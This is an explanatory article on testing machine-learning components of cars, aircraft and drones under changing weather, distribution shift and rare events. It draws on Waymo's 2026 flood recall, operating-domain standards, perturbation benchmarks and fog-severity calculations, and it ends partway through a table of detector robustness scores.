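# Testing machine-learning components under changing weather, distribution shift and rare events, in simulation and on hardware

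## What is being tested, and what can change around it

Cars, aircraft, drones and robots now carry software trained on examples instead of programmed rule by rule, such as a network that finds pedestrians in a camera image or one that turns the image directly into a steering angle. The machine then works in places and seasons, and with sensors, that the examples did not cover. To test such software under changed conditions, a team chooses the conditions that matter, reproduces them in altered recordings, in simulation or with real fog and water, and measures how the behaviour of the software and of the whole machine changes. A flood in Texas in 2026 shows why teams need to measure both.

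On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio during heavy rain. The water washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was injured (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Another Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue earlier that month. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the car on 20 April had "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Four days after the event, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the software could slow the car for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it.

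In San Antonio the software detected the water and the car reacted to it. The failure was in what the car did next. If a test team had collected a thousand photographs of flooded roads before April and scored only the part of the software that finds water, that part could well have passed. A test would have exposed the failure only by scoring the car's movement, with a pass mark such as "halts before the water's edge or takes another road".

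Detecting water may be an easier task than judging whether a car can cross it, and a stricter test of the same part, one that required it to estimate depth or judge passability, might have shown the trouble early. Waymo left the entry for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form. In a later recall, over freeway construction zones, the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) allowed for both sources of error, since the system might give priority to avoiding other hazards or might fail to recognise the zone.

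How early the software detects the water also matters. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second, and to stop within a distance d it must decelerate at v²/2d, where v is its speed. If the software reports the water when it is 60 metres away, the car must decelerate at about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is fairly ordinary braking. At 30 metres it must decelerate at 5.3, which is close to an emergency stop on a wet road. A test that records only whether the software found the water counts both detections as correct.

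The test set should also include shallow water that the car can safely drive through, because a system that stops at every puddle would pass every flood test. In early May a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic, apparently because of water over the road, while witnesses saw human drivers in the next lane get through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

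### Why the errors of a learned component have to be measured

From here on, "component" means a part of a larger system that learned its behaviour from data, such as an object detector or a steering network. The camera, the brakes and any hand-written rule that turns "water ahead" into a target speed belong to the system but are not components.

Most such components are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable numbers. To train a network, an algorithm feeds it labelled examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The program that runs the finished network is short, and it is the same whether the network detects cyclists reliably or misses them in fog. An engineer could read every line of it without finding the fault, because the fault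 is spread across the numbers, and usually no single number represents "cyclist in fog".

Specifications are less helpful for testing machine-learning components than for testing conventional parts. An engineer can specify the pressure a brake valve must reach and how quickly, then test the valve against those requirements. Nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels amount to a flooded road. Labelled examples serve as the definition instead, and if they include no flooded roads at dusk, the definition has an undocumented gap.

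Passing on one input is also weak evidence that a component will pass on similar inputs. In ordinary code, a tester can find the branch points, such as a rule that applies above 50 km/h, and try a value on each side. A neural network has such boundaries too, but nobody can find them by reading the network. For some networks, mathematicians can prove that no pixel change below a given size will alter the output, but rain and glare change many pixels by a lot. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from running the component, and it applies roughly to the range of conditions that the chosen inputs covered.

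### The operating domain

The choice of test inputs depends on the system's operating domain, the stated set of conditions its makers intend it for. Standards call this the operational design domain (ODD). It typically specifies places, types of road, speeds, hours of the day and weather, with limits.

The domain in which a system may operate can carry legal force. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves this domain for driverless cars, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the state's Public Utilities Commission relies on an expansion that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. The DMV can also narrow the domain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), it barred Waymo from the state's freeways a year later, after incidents around emergency vehicles and construction sites, and the company then suspended freeway driving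 in every state.

Waymo first responded to the San Antonio flood by narrowing the domain in which its cars operate. On the day of the event, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed road, and it left the final software fix for later. This is a sensible stopgap, but a person or system now has to detect in time that conditions have left the domain.

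In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had sent a flash-flood advisory, Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One of the newspaper's videographers was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times: in a flooded church car park, on a flooded road that it entered at normal speed, and under a bridge, where it took the lane with the deeper water. A remote agent had to reverse the car out twice. Waymo said that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer a question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

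By November the company was openly relying on the forecast. It suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November in heavy rain and localised flooding, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported, and several of its cars stalled on San Francisco's streets that week. On 23 November it suspended service again, before the next storms arrived. A forecast is enough when the whole city expects the storm. For the burst main, and for a cloudburst like Atlanta's, the test team has to examine how soon the car or its operators detect the edge of the domain, as well as how the car behaves inside it.

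### Perturbation, distribution shift and rare event

Three kinds of change can upset a component, and they call for different tests.

A perturbation is a controlled change to the component's input or surroundings, made to see how its behaviour changes. Rain on a lens is the standard example. Waymo (2022) reported that wet roads produce reflections that its cameras pick up, fog and rain alter the sensor data, and droplets, dirt and ice foul the sensors. If x is a clean image, f is the component and T(x, s) is the same image with rain of severity s on the lens, the tester compares f(x) with f(T(x, s)). The street, the pedestrian and the correct answer are the same in both, so any difference in output comes from the rain.

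Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on, which follows a distribution P, and the data it receives in use, which follows another distribution, Q. A new city, season or camera can cause it. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface and adjusts the driving to suit. Recordings from a warm city would contain mostly normal road surface. The company launched in Denver in September 2026, and in November it was still testing its cars there in snow. The tester has no matched recording of a January street in Denver that differs only in season, so they have to compare average performance on two datasets and then work out what else changed between them, perhaps the traffic or the height of the sun.

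A rare event is a situation, such as the flooded road, that ordinary driving, flying or random sampling will seldom or never produce. If a situation turns up once in a million trips, a team that drives 100,000 trips has about a 90 per cent chance of never meeting it. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, so its fleet would meet the same situation about once every two weeks. Floods do not arrive at such even intervals, though. The Atlanta storm held up "a handful" of cars on one day, by Waymo's count, and one of them got stuck three times.

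Perturbations, distribution shifts and rare events overlap. Heavy rain is a perturbation when a tester sprays it on the lens, and a distribution shift for a component trained in a desert city. Snow is rare in Miami but common in Denver, so it stops being a rare event for a company that expands from Miami to Denver. A rare event can also occur without any shift. The training data may contain floods in the same tiny proportion as the streets do, and the component may still handle them badly because it has seen too few examples. The labels are still useful because each category requires different work. Testers produce a perturbation by altering something and study a shift by collecting data from the new conditions, but they have to search for, simulate or stage a rare event.

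### The ladder of tests

Testers can reproduce these changes at several levels, from recordings to public roads. Each higher level replaces some artificial part of the test with a real one and generally costs more per case.

| Rung | Real | Artificial | Relative cost | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Sensor readings from past drives | Any weather added afterwards | Lowest | What follows once the component's output moves the car |
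| Simulation | The driving software | Sensor readings, vehicle motion, other road users | Low per run, high to build | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Real computer (hardware-in-the-loop) | The software on its own computer, with its delays | Sensor readings, vehicle motion | Moderate | Faults of real lenses, tyres and brakes |
| Real vehicle (vehicle-in-the-loop) | The moving vehicle, its computer and brakes | Some inputs or surroundings, such as a pedestrian inserted into the camera image | High | How the sensors would respond to the inserted objects if they were real |
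| Staged site | The whole vehicle, with physical water, fog or dummies | The timing and choice of events; often the rain itself | Higher per case | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
| Normal operation | Everything | Nothing | Highest, and the public shares the risk | Conditions that happened not to occur |

The flood shows that a rung is only as useful as the case a team tests on it. In February 2026, two months before the San Antonio incident, Waymo (2026) presented a generator of artificial camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). One of its sample scenes showed a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water, with furniture floating in it. The company could therefore already simulate a flood. But the speed of approach and the force of the water on the car mattered in April, and both differ between a dead-end street under still water and a 40 mph road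 beside a rising creek.

### Open loop and closed loop

The lowest rung of the ladder is open-loop testing, which runs the component on recorded data, so its output has no effect on the next input. Most of the other rungs are closed-loop tests, where the output moves a real or simulated vehicle and so changes the next input.

Suppose a human driver approaches a flooded road and stops at the edge, and a team replays the recording to a driving system that would have slowed to 15 mph and carried on. The next frame still shows the car stopped before the water, because that is what the human did. The team can compare the system's requested speed with the human's at each moment and may notice a discrepancy, but the recording has no frames of the car in the water, and replaying it cannot produce any.

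Open-loop tests can hide small errors that add up in closed loop. Suppose a steering network errs to the left by 2 centimetres per frame, at ten frames a second. In open loop, each frame starts from the human driver's position, so the average error stays at 2 centimetres and looks negligible. In closed loop, the car is a metre off course after five seconds unless the network corrects itself. A network that steers back whenever the car drifts can have the same open-loop error and still drive well. This is why results on recorded data predict behaviour on the road rather poorly, as a later section shows.

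In a closed-loop simulator test, everything the car meets after its first action comes from a model of tyres, water and other drivers, and that model may be wrong. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are open-loop when the bench replays a recording and closed-loop when a simulator computes the next input from the system's commands.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

A team may run any of these tests to find failures and repair them, or to estimate how often failures will happen in operation and so decide whether the system is fit for the road. The recall form shows the difference. Waymo entered 100 per cent as the share of vehicles with the defect because they all ran the affected software. That figure does not measure how often a Waymo car drives into a flood, and a single incident that left a car in a creek was enough to establish the defect.

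A team looking for failures does well to test conditions where they are likely, such as deep water, dusk or a fast road. The failure rate in those tests then depends on which conditions the team chose, so it can't be read as the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a car fails in 40 of 200 simulated floods. If floods occur on one in a million trips, and the simulated floods resemble real ones, the estimate is one flood failure in five million trips. The resemblance to real floods is usually the doubtful assumption, and much of the section on rare failures covers how to deal with it.

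Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how easily the aims get mixed up after a repair. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass buses that had their red lights flashing. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Those violations prove that the fixed software could still fail, but not that it failed as often as before, because the cars may have met many more buses in the later months, or schools may have started to watch for violations. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, but calculating a rate also requires the number of stopped buses that the cars encountered. Waymo replied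 that it had received no citations since March 2026, but that count also lacks the number of encounters, and it leaves out any violations for which nobody issued a citation.

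## Listing the conditions to test

A team must define a condition exactly before testing a car in that condition or counting how often cars meet it. "It must work in winter" is too vague for either purpose, because a simulator or a weather chamber needs numbers. To make a usable list, the team writes the operating domain as attributes with ranges and works out how each attribute affects the sensors and the vehicle. It then adds conditions from incidents and from just outside the domain, and removes any that cannot lead to harm.

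### Writing the domain as attributes

Road-vehicle teams can start from the attributes in PAS 1883, which the British standards body BSI published in 2020, or in the later international standard ISO 34503. Both taxonomies sort the attributes into scenery (road type, surface, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, dust and spray, light) and dynamic elements, chiefly other road users. The team gives each attribute a range or set of values.

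For a city car, "winter" might mean air temperatures from −15 to 5 °C, snowfall that leaves visibility of at least 200 metres, and a sun between 10 degrees below and 20 degrees above the horizon. The road surface might be dry, wet, slushy, snow-packed or icy, and the lane markings visible, partly covered or covered. Other road users would include snowploughs, and pedestrians who walk in the road because snow blocks the pavement.

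Five road surfaces, four levels of snowfall, four levels of light, three states of the road markings and four traffic arrangements make 960 combinations. Some hardly ever occur, such as heavy snowfall on a dry road, so the real domain is usually smaller than the full grid.

ISO 34503 also separates the stated operating domain from the target operational domain, the real conditions that the vehicle may meet. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that nobody can specify the target domain completely. The makers try to bring the stated domain close to it and must ensure that the system runs only inside the stated domain. If the stated domain ends at light snow, an ice storm lies outside it, but the cars may still be on the road when the storm arrives.

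### From an attribute to a triggering condition

Besides a range of temperatures, testers need to know what could go wrong. For this, road-vehicle teams use ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with departures from specified behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 explicitly includes the weaknesses of learned components, which ISO 26262 covers poorly.

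The central idea in ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a condition in a scenario that activates a weakness of the system and leads to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The weakness does no harm on a straight road, but when a slower car is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late, so the cruise control reacts late. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the surrounding traffic.

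The team therefore goes through the attributes and asks how each one affects every sensor and the motion of the vehicle. Snowfall lowers the contrast of the camera image, produces stray lidar echoes and can cake the radar cover. Packed snow on the road has little effect on the radar but greatly increases the braking distance. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.8) and about 49 metres on packed snow (0.2). A pedestrian detector with a range of 40 metres is adequate on dry asphalt but not on packed snow. Its images may be equally clear on both surfaces, so a team that considered only the sensors would miss the problem.

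Each entry on the list is still only a candidate. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes checking a candidate by running the same test cases with and without the condition, comparing the results, and finding the threshold at which the condition begins to affect the output.

### Conditions from the field, and from outside the domain

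A careful team would probably list both standing water and speed limit as attributes, but in separate rows. In San Antonio, the danger came from the two together. The Atlanta storm adds flooding that starts before any official warning and water that is deeper in one lane than in the next. A team that mines incident reports should copy the whole combination of conditions into its list, along with what the vehicle did.

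Field data can also contain errors that no report explains. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, note that ISO 21448 gives a list of scenario factors, not presented as exhaustive, but no concrete method for finding new ones. They use statistical tests and a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities that can link scene conditions to perception errors, to pick out scenes for experts to examine. The experts propose conditions that might have caused the errors, and the team adds these to the network and tests again. The method still depends on an expert who can recognise the cause in the scene.

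The list also needs conditions just beyond the stated limits, because vehicles cross those limits. If the domain ends at a visibility of 200 metres, the team might add tests at 150 and 100 metres. These tests need different pass criteria from those inside the domain, where the car has to drive correctly. The team checks whether the component's errors grow gradually or suddenly, and whether the system detects that it has left the domain and safely stops or hands over control.

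### Striking conditions off

Once incidents and outside cases are added, the list is too long to test, so the team removes the conditions that have no causal path to harm. It should record the reason for each removal, because different changes can invalidate different reasons. A condition that cannot occur may become possible if the domain changes, and one that affects no sensor may start to matter when a sensor is changed. If a condition had no effect in tests, that result applies only to the software version tested, since a retrained network may behave differently. A condition that the team cannot produce should stay on the list, marked as untested, because the lack of a test is not a reason to remove it.

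### How aviation splits the domain

Aviation borrowed the concept of the operational design domain from the car industry but applies it to a smaller part of the system. For cars, the domain belongs to the whole driving system or feature. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it, in the wording that Cappi and colleagues quote, as the conditions under which "a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as intended". A constituent is the learned model or models plus the processing before and after them. In aviation, the whole system has a separate operational domain. EASA (2024) published this guidance in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on artificial intelligence, which helps applicants prepare for approval but is not a regulation.

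*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) applies the split between constituent and model to a learned function used during take-off. It describes the domain by altitude and by Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. The constituent covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. If engineers have too little take-off data from below sea level, they restrict the model inside the constituent to altitudes of zero and above. At −500 feet the model then has no pass mark, and the constituent passes if it keeps the input away from the model and uses something else. The constituent and the model therefore need separate lists of test conditions, with different expected results for the same point.

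The example also includes an error in the domain. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off, so if the maker hasn't excluded them, the domain in operation reaches about Mach 0.5. A few rows beyond Mach 0.4 would have prepared the team for this.

Kaakai and colleagues divide the parameters into environmental ones such as wind and dust, operational ones such as altitude and pitch, and system health, meaning whether the function must still work after a fault such as a sensor failure. A list that starts from the weather can easily omit system health. They also classify data by where it lies in the domain. An edge case has one parameter at its limit, a corner case has several, and an outlier lies outside the domain. An "inlier" is an outlier that a processing error has moved inside, as when a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000. Inliers are worth testing separately because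 the model gives a normal-looking answer for the wrong input.

Applicants have to connect the two layers, which is difficult. If a landing system must work in mist, they have to translate "mist" into a range of contrast or brightness in the images, and Cappi and colleagues insist on a stated justification for that translation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance from EASA on how to do this. Yet according to Stefani (2026), EASA's guidelines require the applicant to demonstrate that the constituent's domain is complete.

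EASA is preparing formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). On 3 June 2026 it added a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. The industry standard that should supply the process, ED-324/ARP6983, has been slower. Its committee told US regulators in August 2025 that it aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), and EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

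### The review of 38 image perturbations

A team could also skip the analysis and take its conditions from the research literature. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compiled such a list and tried it out. They ranked the 2,943 papers from their search by citations and date, then read down the ranking until ten studies in a row added nothing new. Their list has 38 kinds of image change in eight groups, including noise, blur, weather effects and colour shifts.

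They then removed five kinds that produced invalid driving images, such as rotations that can turn the road upside down. They also removed zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame and the simulators allowed 33.3. Zoom blur may well matter to a camera, so this counts as a "we cannot produce it" removal.

They tested the remaining 32 perturbations, each at five severity levels, on two systems. SegFormer, a network that assigns each pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, ran in open loop on rendered street images. They measured the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. DAVE-2, a network that steers and sets the throttle, ran in closed loop on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. With ten roads and five severity levels, each DAVE-2 success rate covers 50 runs.

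| Perturbation | SegFormer, mean overlap | DAVE-2 in Udacity, roads completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, roads completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

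The ranking of conditions changes from column to column. Impulse noise and a perturbation that blends two regions of the image did the most damage to SegFormer, but impulse noise barely affected DAVE-2. The results support the conclusion that a team can't copy a ranking of dangerous conditions from somebody else's system. They don't show that component tests mislead about whole systems, since SegFormer never drove a car and the driving tests used another network. The two simulators also differ in how they model the car's motion, and each had its own trained copy of DAVE-2.

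Lambertenghi and colleagues report in the abstract that all categories of perturbation exposed robustness problems, but this is only weakly true of zigzag lines, which left the overlap score and both success rates unchanged. With them, the car only steered less steadily and finished the roads somewhat sooner. In the results section they write that "most" perturbations had an impact, which fits the numbers better. Small differences mean little, because ten clean roads without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter.

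The study also can't be used to estimate how often these failures would occur on a road, since nobody knows how often a real camera encounters the equivalent of false colour. The list is also incomplete, because it collects changes that researchers had found convenient to make to an image. It includes fog and snow but not rain. By July 2026 the suite had grown to 41 kinds of perturbation, according to *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). A team should base its own list on the operating domain and use a catalogue like this to check it.

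### A worked example: finding the runway

During the approach, a camera on an aircraft's nose films the runway, and a learned detector draws a box around it. Later stages find the runway's corners inside the box and calculate the aircraft's position. Cappi and colleagues defined the domain of such a detector as a cone of positions in front of the runway, with limits on the aircraft's attitude. They then narrowed it to airports with the standard threshold stripes and to images with one fully visible runway to land on.

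They also limited it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced their images, could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. Because the domain was a written document, they could state this limit openly. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to airports with several runways, which handle about 80 per cent of commercial traffic, and to flight simulators that can render clouds. It kept the fair-weather limit, however, so that it could compare the image sources.

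In the table below, the ranges for distance, path angles, yaw and roll come from Bougacha and colleagues. The other rows are examples of what a team would add if the system had to work in ordinary weather. The pixel counts assume Bougacha and colleagues' image format (1,024 pixels across a 60-degree view) and a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long.

| Condition | Affected quantity | Range to test | Reason |
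|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | Size of the runway in the image | 6,000 to 280 m | The runway is about 7 pixels wide at the far end and 140 at the near end |
| Vertical path angle | Apparent length of the runway | 1.8° to 5.2° | From 6,000 m the runway is about 10 pixels tall at the lowest angle and 28 at the highest |
| Lateral path angle | Slant of the outline | −3° to 3° | From one side, the symmetrical outline becomes skewed |
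| Yaw (where the nose points) | Position across the image | ±24° beyond 2,500 m, ±18.5° closer in | In a crosswind the nose points away from the runway, which moves towards the edge of the image |
| Roll | Tilt of the runway | ±30° beyond 4,500 m, then ±15°, and ±10° within 2,500 m | An upright box around a tilted runway contains more of the surroundings |
| Other runways | Number of possible targets | None, parallel, crossing | The detector may choose the wrong one |
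| Runway markings | Detail inside the outline | Fresh, worn, covered by tyre rubber | Close in, the detector may depend on the stripes and the number |
| Fog or haze | Contrast | Clear air down to a visibility of 550 m | The distant runway disappears first, which delays detection |
| Sun position | Brightness and glare | High sun to dusk, including low sun behind the runway | Glare can wash out the part of the image that contains the runway |
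| Snow on the ground | Contrast between runway and surroundings | None, patchy, complete | The outline may vanish, or the network may have learned to rely on green grass |
| Water or ice on the lens window | Sharpness, blocked areas | Dry, droplets, partial ice | The runway may be behind the blocked area |
| Position just outside the cone | Size and slant, as above | Lateral angle 3° to 4°, distance 6,000 to 7,000 m | Shows whether accuracy falls gradually and whether the system withdraws |

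The row on ice came from an attempt to remove the row on air temperature. Air temperature seems to affect an image only when ice forms on the lens window. Writing down the reason for removing the temperature row exposes that exception, which needs a row of its own. Crosswind is safer to remove, because it affects the image mainly through yaw and roll, which the table already includes.

The last row needs careful bookkeeping. Bougacha and colleagues label runways in a band just beyond the cone as "extended" and also score detectors on them. The positions of some runways differ by a few metres between their image sources, so an aircraft position near the edge can lie inside the cone in one source and outside it in another.

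### What nobody thought of

A list made in advance can't include a condition that nobody imagined. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that is inside the domain on every listed parameter but would be outside it if one more parameter were listed. In their take-off example, the domain specifies altitude and speed but not air temperature. In unusually warm air, the model receives a normal-looking altitude and speed but gives an answer suited to a different speed. A dataset can still cover this domain completely, because completeness is measured only against the listed parameters.

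Incident mining adds missing parameters only after something has gone wrong, and only if the report records them. Ordinary field data can reveal them earlier. When Cappi and colleagues compared real landing videos with their synthetic images, the runways in the videos were further towards the bottom right of the frame, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit. None of their six geometric parameters covered camera position.

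Tests outside the domain mostly extend the parameters already listed. They would reveal a problem at Mach 0.5, but would reveal a temperature problem only by luck if nobody varies temperature. Still, training on listed conditions can help with unlisted ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained SegFormer on perturbed images, which did not include rain, and its overlap score on simulated rain rose from 0.385 to 0.650. On clean images it rose only from 0.663 to 0.718, so most of the gain in rain probably came from the perturbations and not from the extra training images. This result covers one network and one simulated rain, but it suggests that a broad list also gives some protection against conditions that are not on it.

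In-service monitoring is the solution that EASA and the industry rely on most, but it is weakest at detecting novel conditions. A monitor can check the listed conditions, such as whether the aircraft is inside the cone. Kaakai and colleagues concede that it may not detect novelty at all, because if the engineers had known which feature to watch, they would have listed it. Sometimes the monitor can detect the effect instead, when the model's output leaves its permitted range. Computer searches for failures, covered in a later section, can find bad combinations of the parameters in a simulator, but they also cannot find problems that depend on anything the simulator leaves out.

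Discovering a condition late also affects earlier test results. Once the team adds air temperature to the take-off list, an earlier result counts as coverage only if the temperature during that test is known. The team can recover it only if the recordings kept data that nobody needed at the time.

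## Setting severity levels and finding the point of failure

A team that plans to test in fog still has to decide how thick the fog should be. Many tools for altering images offer five severity levels, and Lambertenghi and colleagues used five for every perturbation in their study. The levels only rank one tool's images from mild to strong, and level 3 of its snow need not be as hard as level 3 of its fog. Nobody can look up a level in a forecast or measure it at the roadside, so an operator whose detector passes at level 3 and fails at level 4 still doesn't know when to keep the cars off the road.

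### From visibility to the extinction coefficient

Fog removes light from a beam at a rate β per metre, the extinction coefficient. The contrast of an object against its background therefore falls with distance d as

C(d) = C₀ e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air. Visibility V is the distance at which the contrast falls to a fixed threshold, usually 5 per cent of C₀. Setting e^(−βV) = 0.05 gives βV = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so β ≈ 3/V. For V = 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre. A pedestrian 20 metres away in this fog keeps about 30 per cent of the contrast, and one 40 metres away keeps 9 per cent.

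A visibility figure has to be given with its threshold. Some sources use 2 per cent, which gives β ≈ 3.9/V, or 0.078 per metre at a visibility of 50 metres. A team that puts a visibility from such a source into 3/V makes its fog about a quarter too thin.

We can also use the formula to identify image tools whose fog matches no real fog. Suppose a tool fades every pixel halfway to grey. Halving the contrast of an object 10 metres away implies β = 0.069 and a visibility of 43 metres, but for an object 100 metres away in the same picture it implies a visibility of 433 metres. To avoid this, a tool has to add fog according to distance, as the next section explains.

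Fog visibility in metres also applies to more than one sensor. A lidar pulse travels through the fog out and back, so its signal falls roughly as e^(−2βd). With a visibility of 50 metres, the lidar echo from an object 40 metres away has under 1 per cent of its clear-air strength, while the camera keeps 9 per cent of the object's contrast.

### Units for the other conditions

| Condition | Unit | Possible levels | What the unit leaves out |
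|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility in metres, with its threshold | 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 | Patchiness; the glow of the car's own headlights at night |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | 2, 10, 25, 50 | Water on the lens; spray from other vehicles |
| Darkness | Illuminance in lux | 10,000 (overcast day), 400 (sunrise), 10 (street lamps), 0.2 (full moon) | Glare, and where the light comes from |
| Road surface | Friction coefficient | 0.8 (dry), 0.5 (wet), 0.2 (packed snow), 0.1 (ice) | Patches, such as ice under one wheel |
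| Wind | Metres per second, with height and averaging time | 5, 10, 15, 20 | Gusts, and turbulence behind buildings |

Equal steps in a physical quantity rarely produce equal steps in difficulty. For an object 30 metres away, a drop in visibility from 1,000 to 950 metres changes almost nothing, while a drop from 100 to 50 metres cuts the remaining contrast from 41 to 17 per cent. It therefore makes sense to halve the visibility at each step, and to divide illuminance by ten or more. Braking distance is proportional to one over friction, so at 50 km/h lowering friction from 0.8 to 0.5 adds only 7 metres, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 49. Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, and a drone that can fly at 15 metres per second makes hardly any headway against a wind of 14.

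Testers should measure the severity of rain in more than one unit. Even at 25 millimetres per hour, the drops in the air typically leave a visibility of a kilometre or so, which hardly affects a city car. Water on the lens impairs the camera far more, and how much collects there depends on the wipers, the airflow and the spray from the lorry ahead, so testers should also record the share of the lens that water covers. For glare, they should record at least the sun's height and its angle from the camera's axis, since the same sun is harmless when it is behind the car.

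### A severity ramp, step by step

In a severity ramp, the team worsens one condition step by step until performance falls below a requirement. The team should set the requirement before the first run, because after seeing the results it may be tempted to choose one just low enough for the component to pass.

A car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road (friction 0.5), for example, takes about 20 metres to brake, and covers another 7 if the software needs half a second to react. Its pedestrian detector must therefore find a pedestrian 27 metres away, and the team might require it to do so in 95 per cent of scenes.

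The team runs the same 1,000 scenes at each visibility, so that any difference comes from the fog. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 99 per cent of scenes at 400 metres, 97 per cent at 200 and 84 per cent at 100. The failure point lies between 200 and 100 metres. The team tries 140, roughly the geometric mean of the two, and gets 96 per cent, then tries 120 and gets 92. The team should state the limit as 140 metres, the lowest visibility at which the detector passed, and treat anything below that as a failure.

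How far this narrowing is worthwhile depends on the number of scenes. If the detector passes 95 scenes out of 100, its true pass rate could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent, and the results at 140 and 120 metres would be hard to tell apart. With 1,000 scenes and the same pass rate, the range shrinks to roughly 93.5 to 96.3 per cent.

The 140-metre limit holds only for this speed and road. At 30 km/h the car needs 11 metres to stop. Contrast depends only on the ratio d/V, so if detection depended on contrast alone, the limit would fall to about 60 metres. It might be even lower, since a nearer pedestrian is also larger in the image.

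### The average first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, turned the ramp into a single score for a detector. They start from a clean image x and add a condition, such as fog, at a strength i between 0 and 1. The first failure coefficient of that image is the lowest strength at which the detector's output no longer matches its output on the clean image:

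FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) ≁ M(x) }

Here M is the detector, φ(x, i) is the altered image, and ≁ means the detector changes the object's class or moves its box by more than a set tolerance. The average over all test images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC). A higher score means the detector tolerates more severe alterations before it first fails.

The definition compares the detector's output on degraded images with its own output on clean images, not with the correct labels. A detector that mistakes a lorry for a bus in clear air, and still does so in the thickest fog, gets a perfect score. The AFFC therefore has to be reported alongside an ordinary accuracy score on clean images.

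Pettersen and Zhu took 60 dashcam images and 40 from COCO, a general photo collection. They applied seven conditions from an open-source image library in steps of 2.5 per cent, then ran four publicly available detectors on the results.

| AFFC, in per cent | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
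| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
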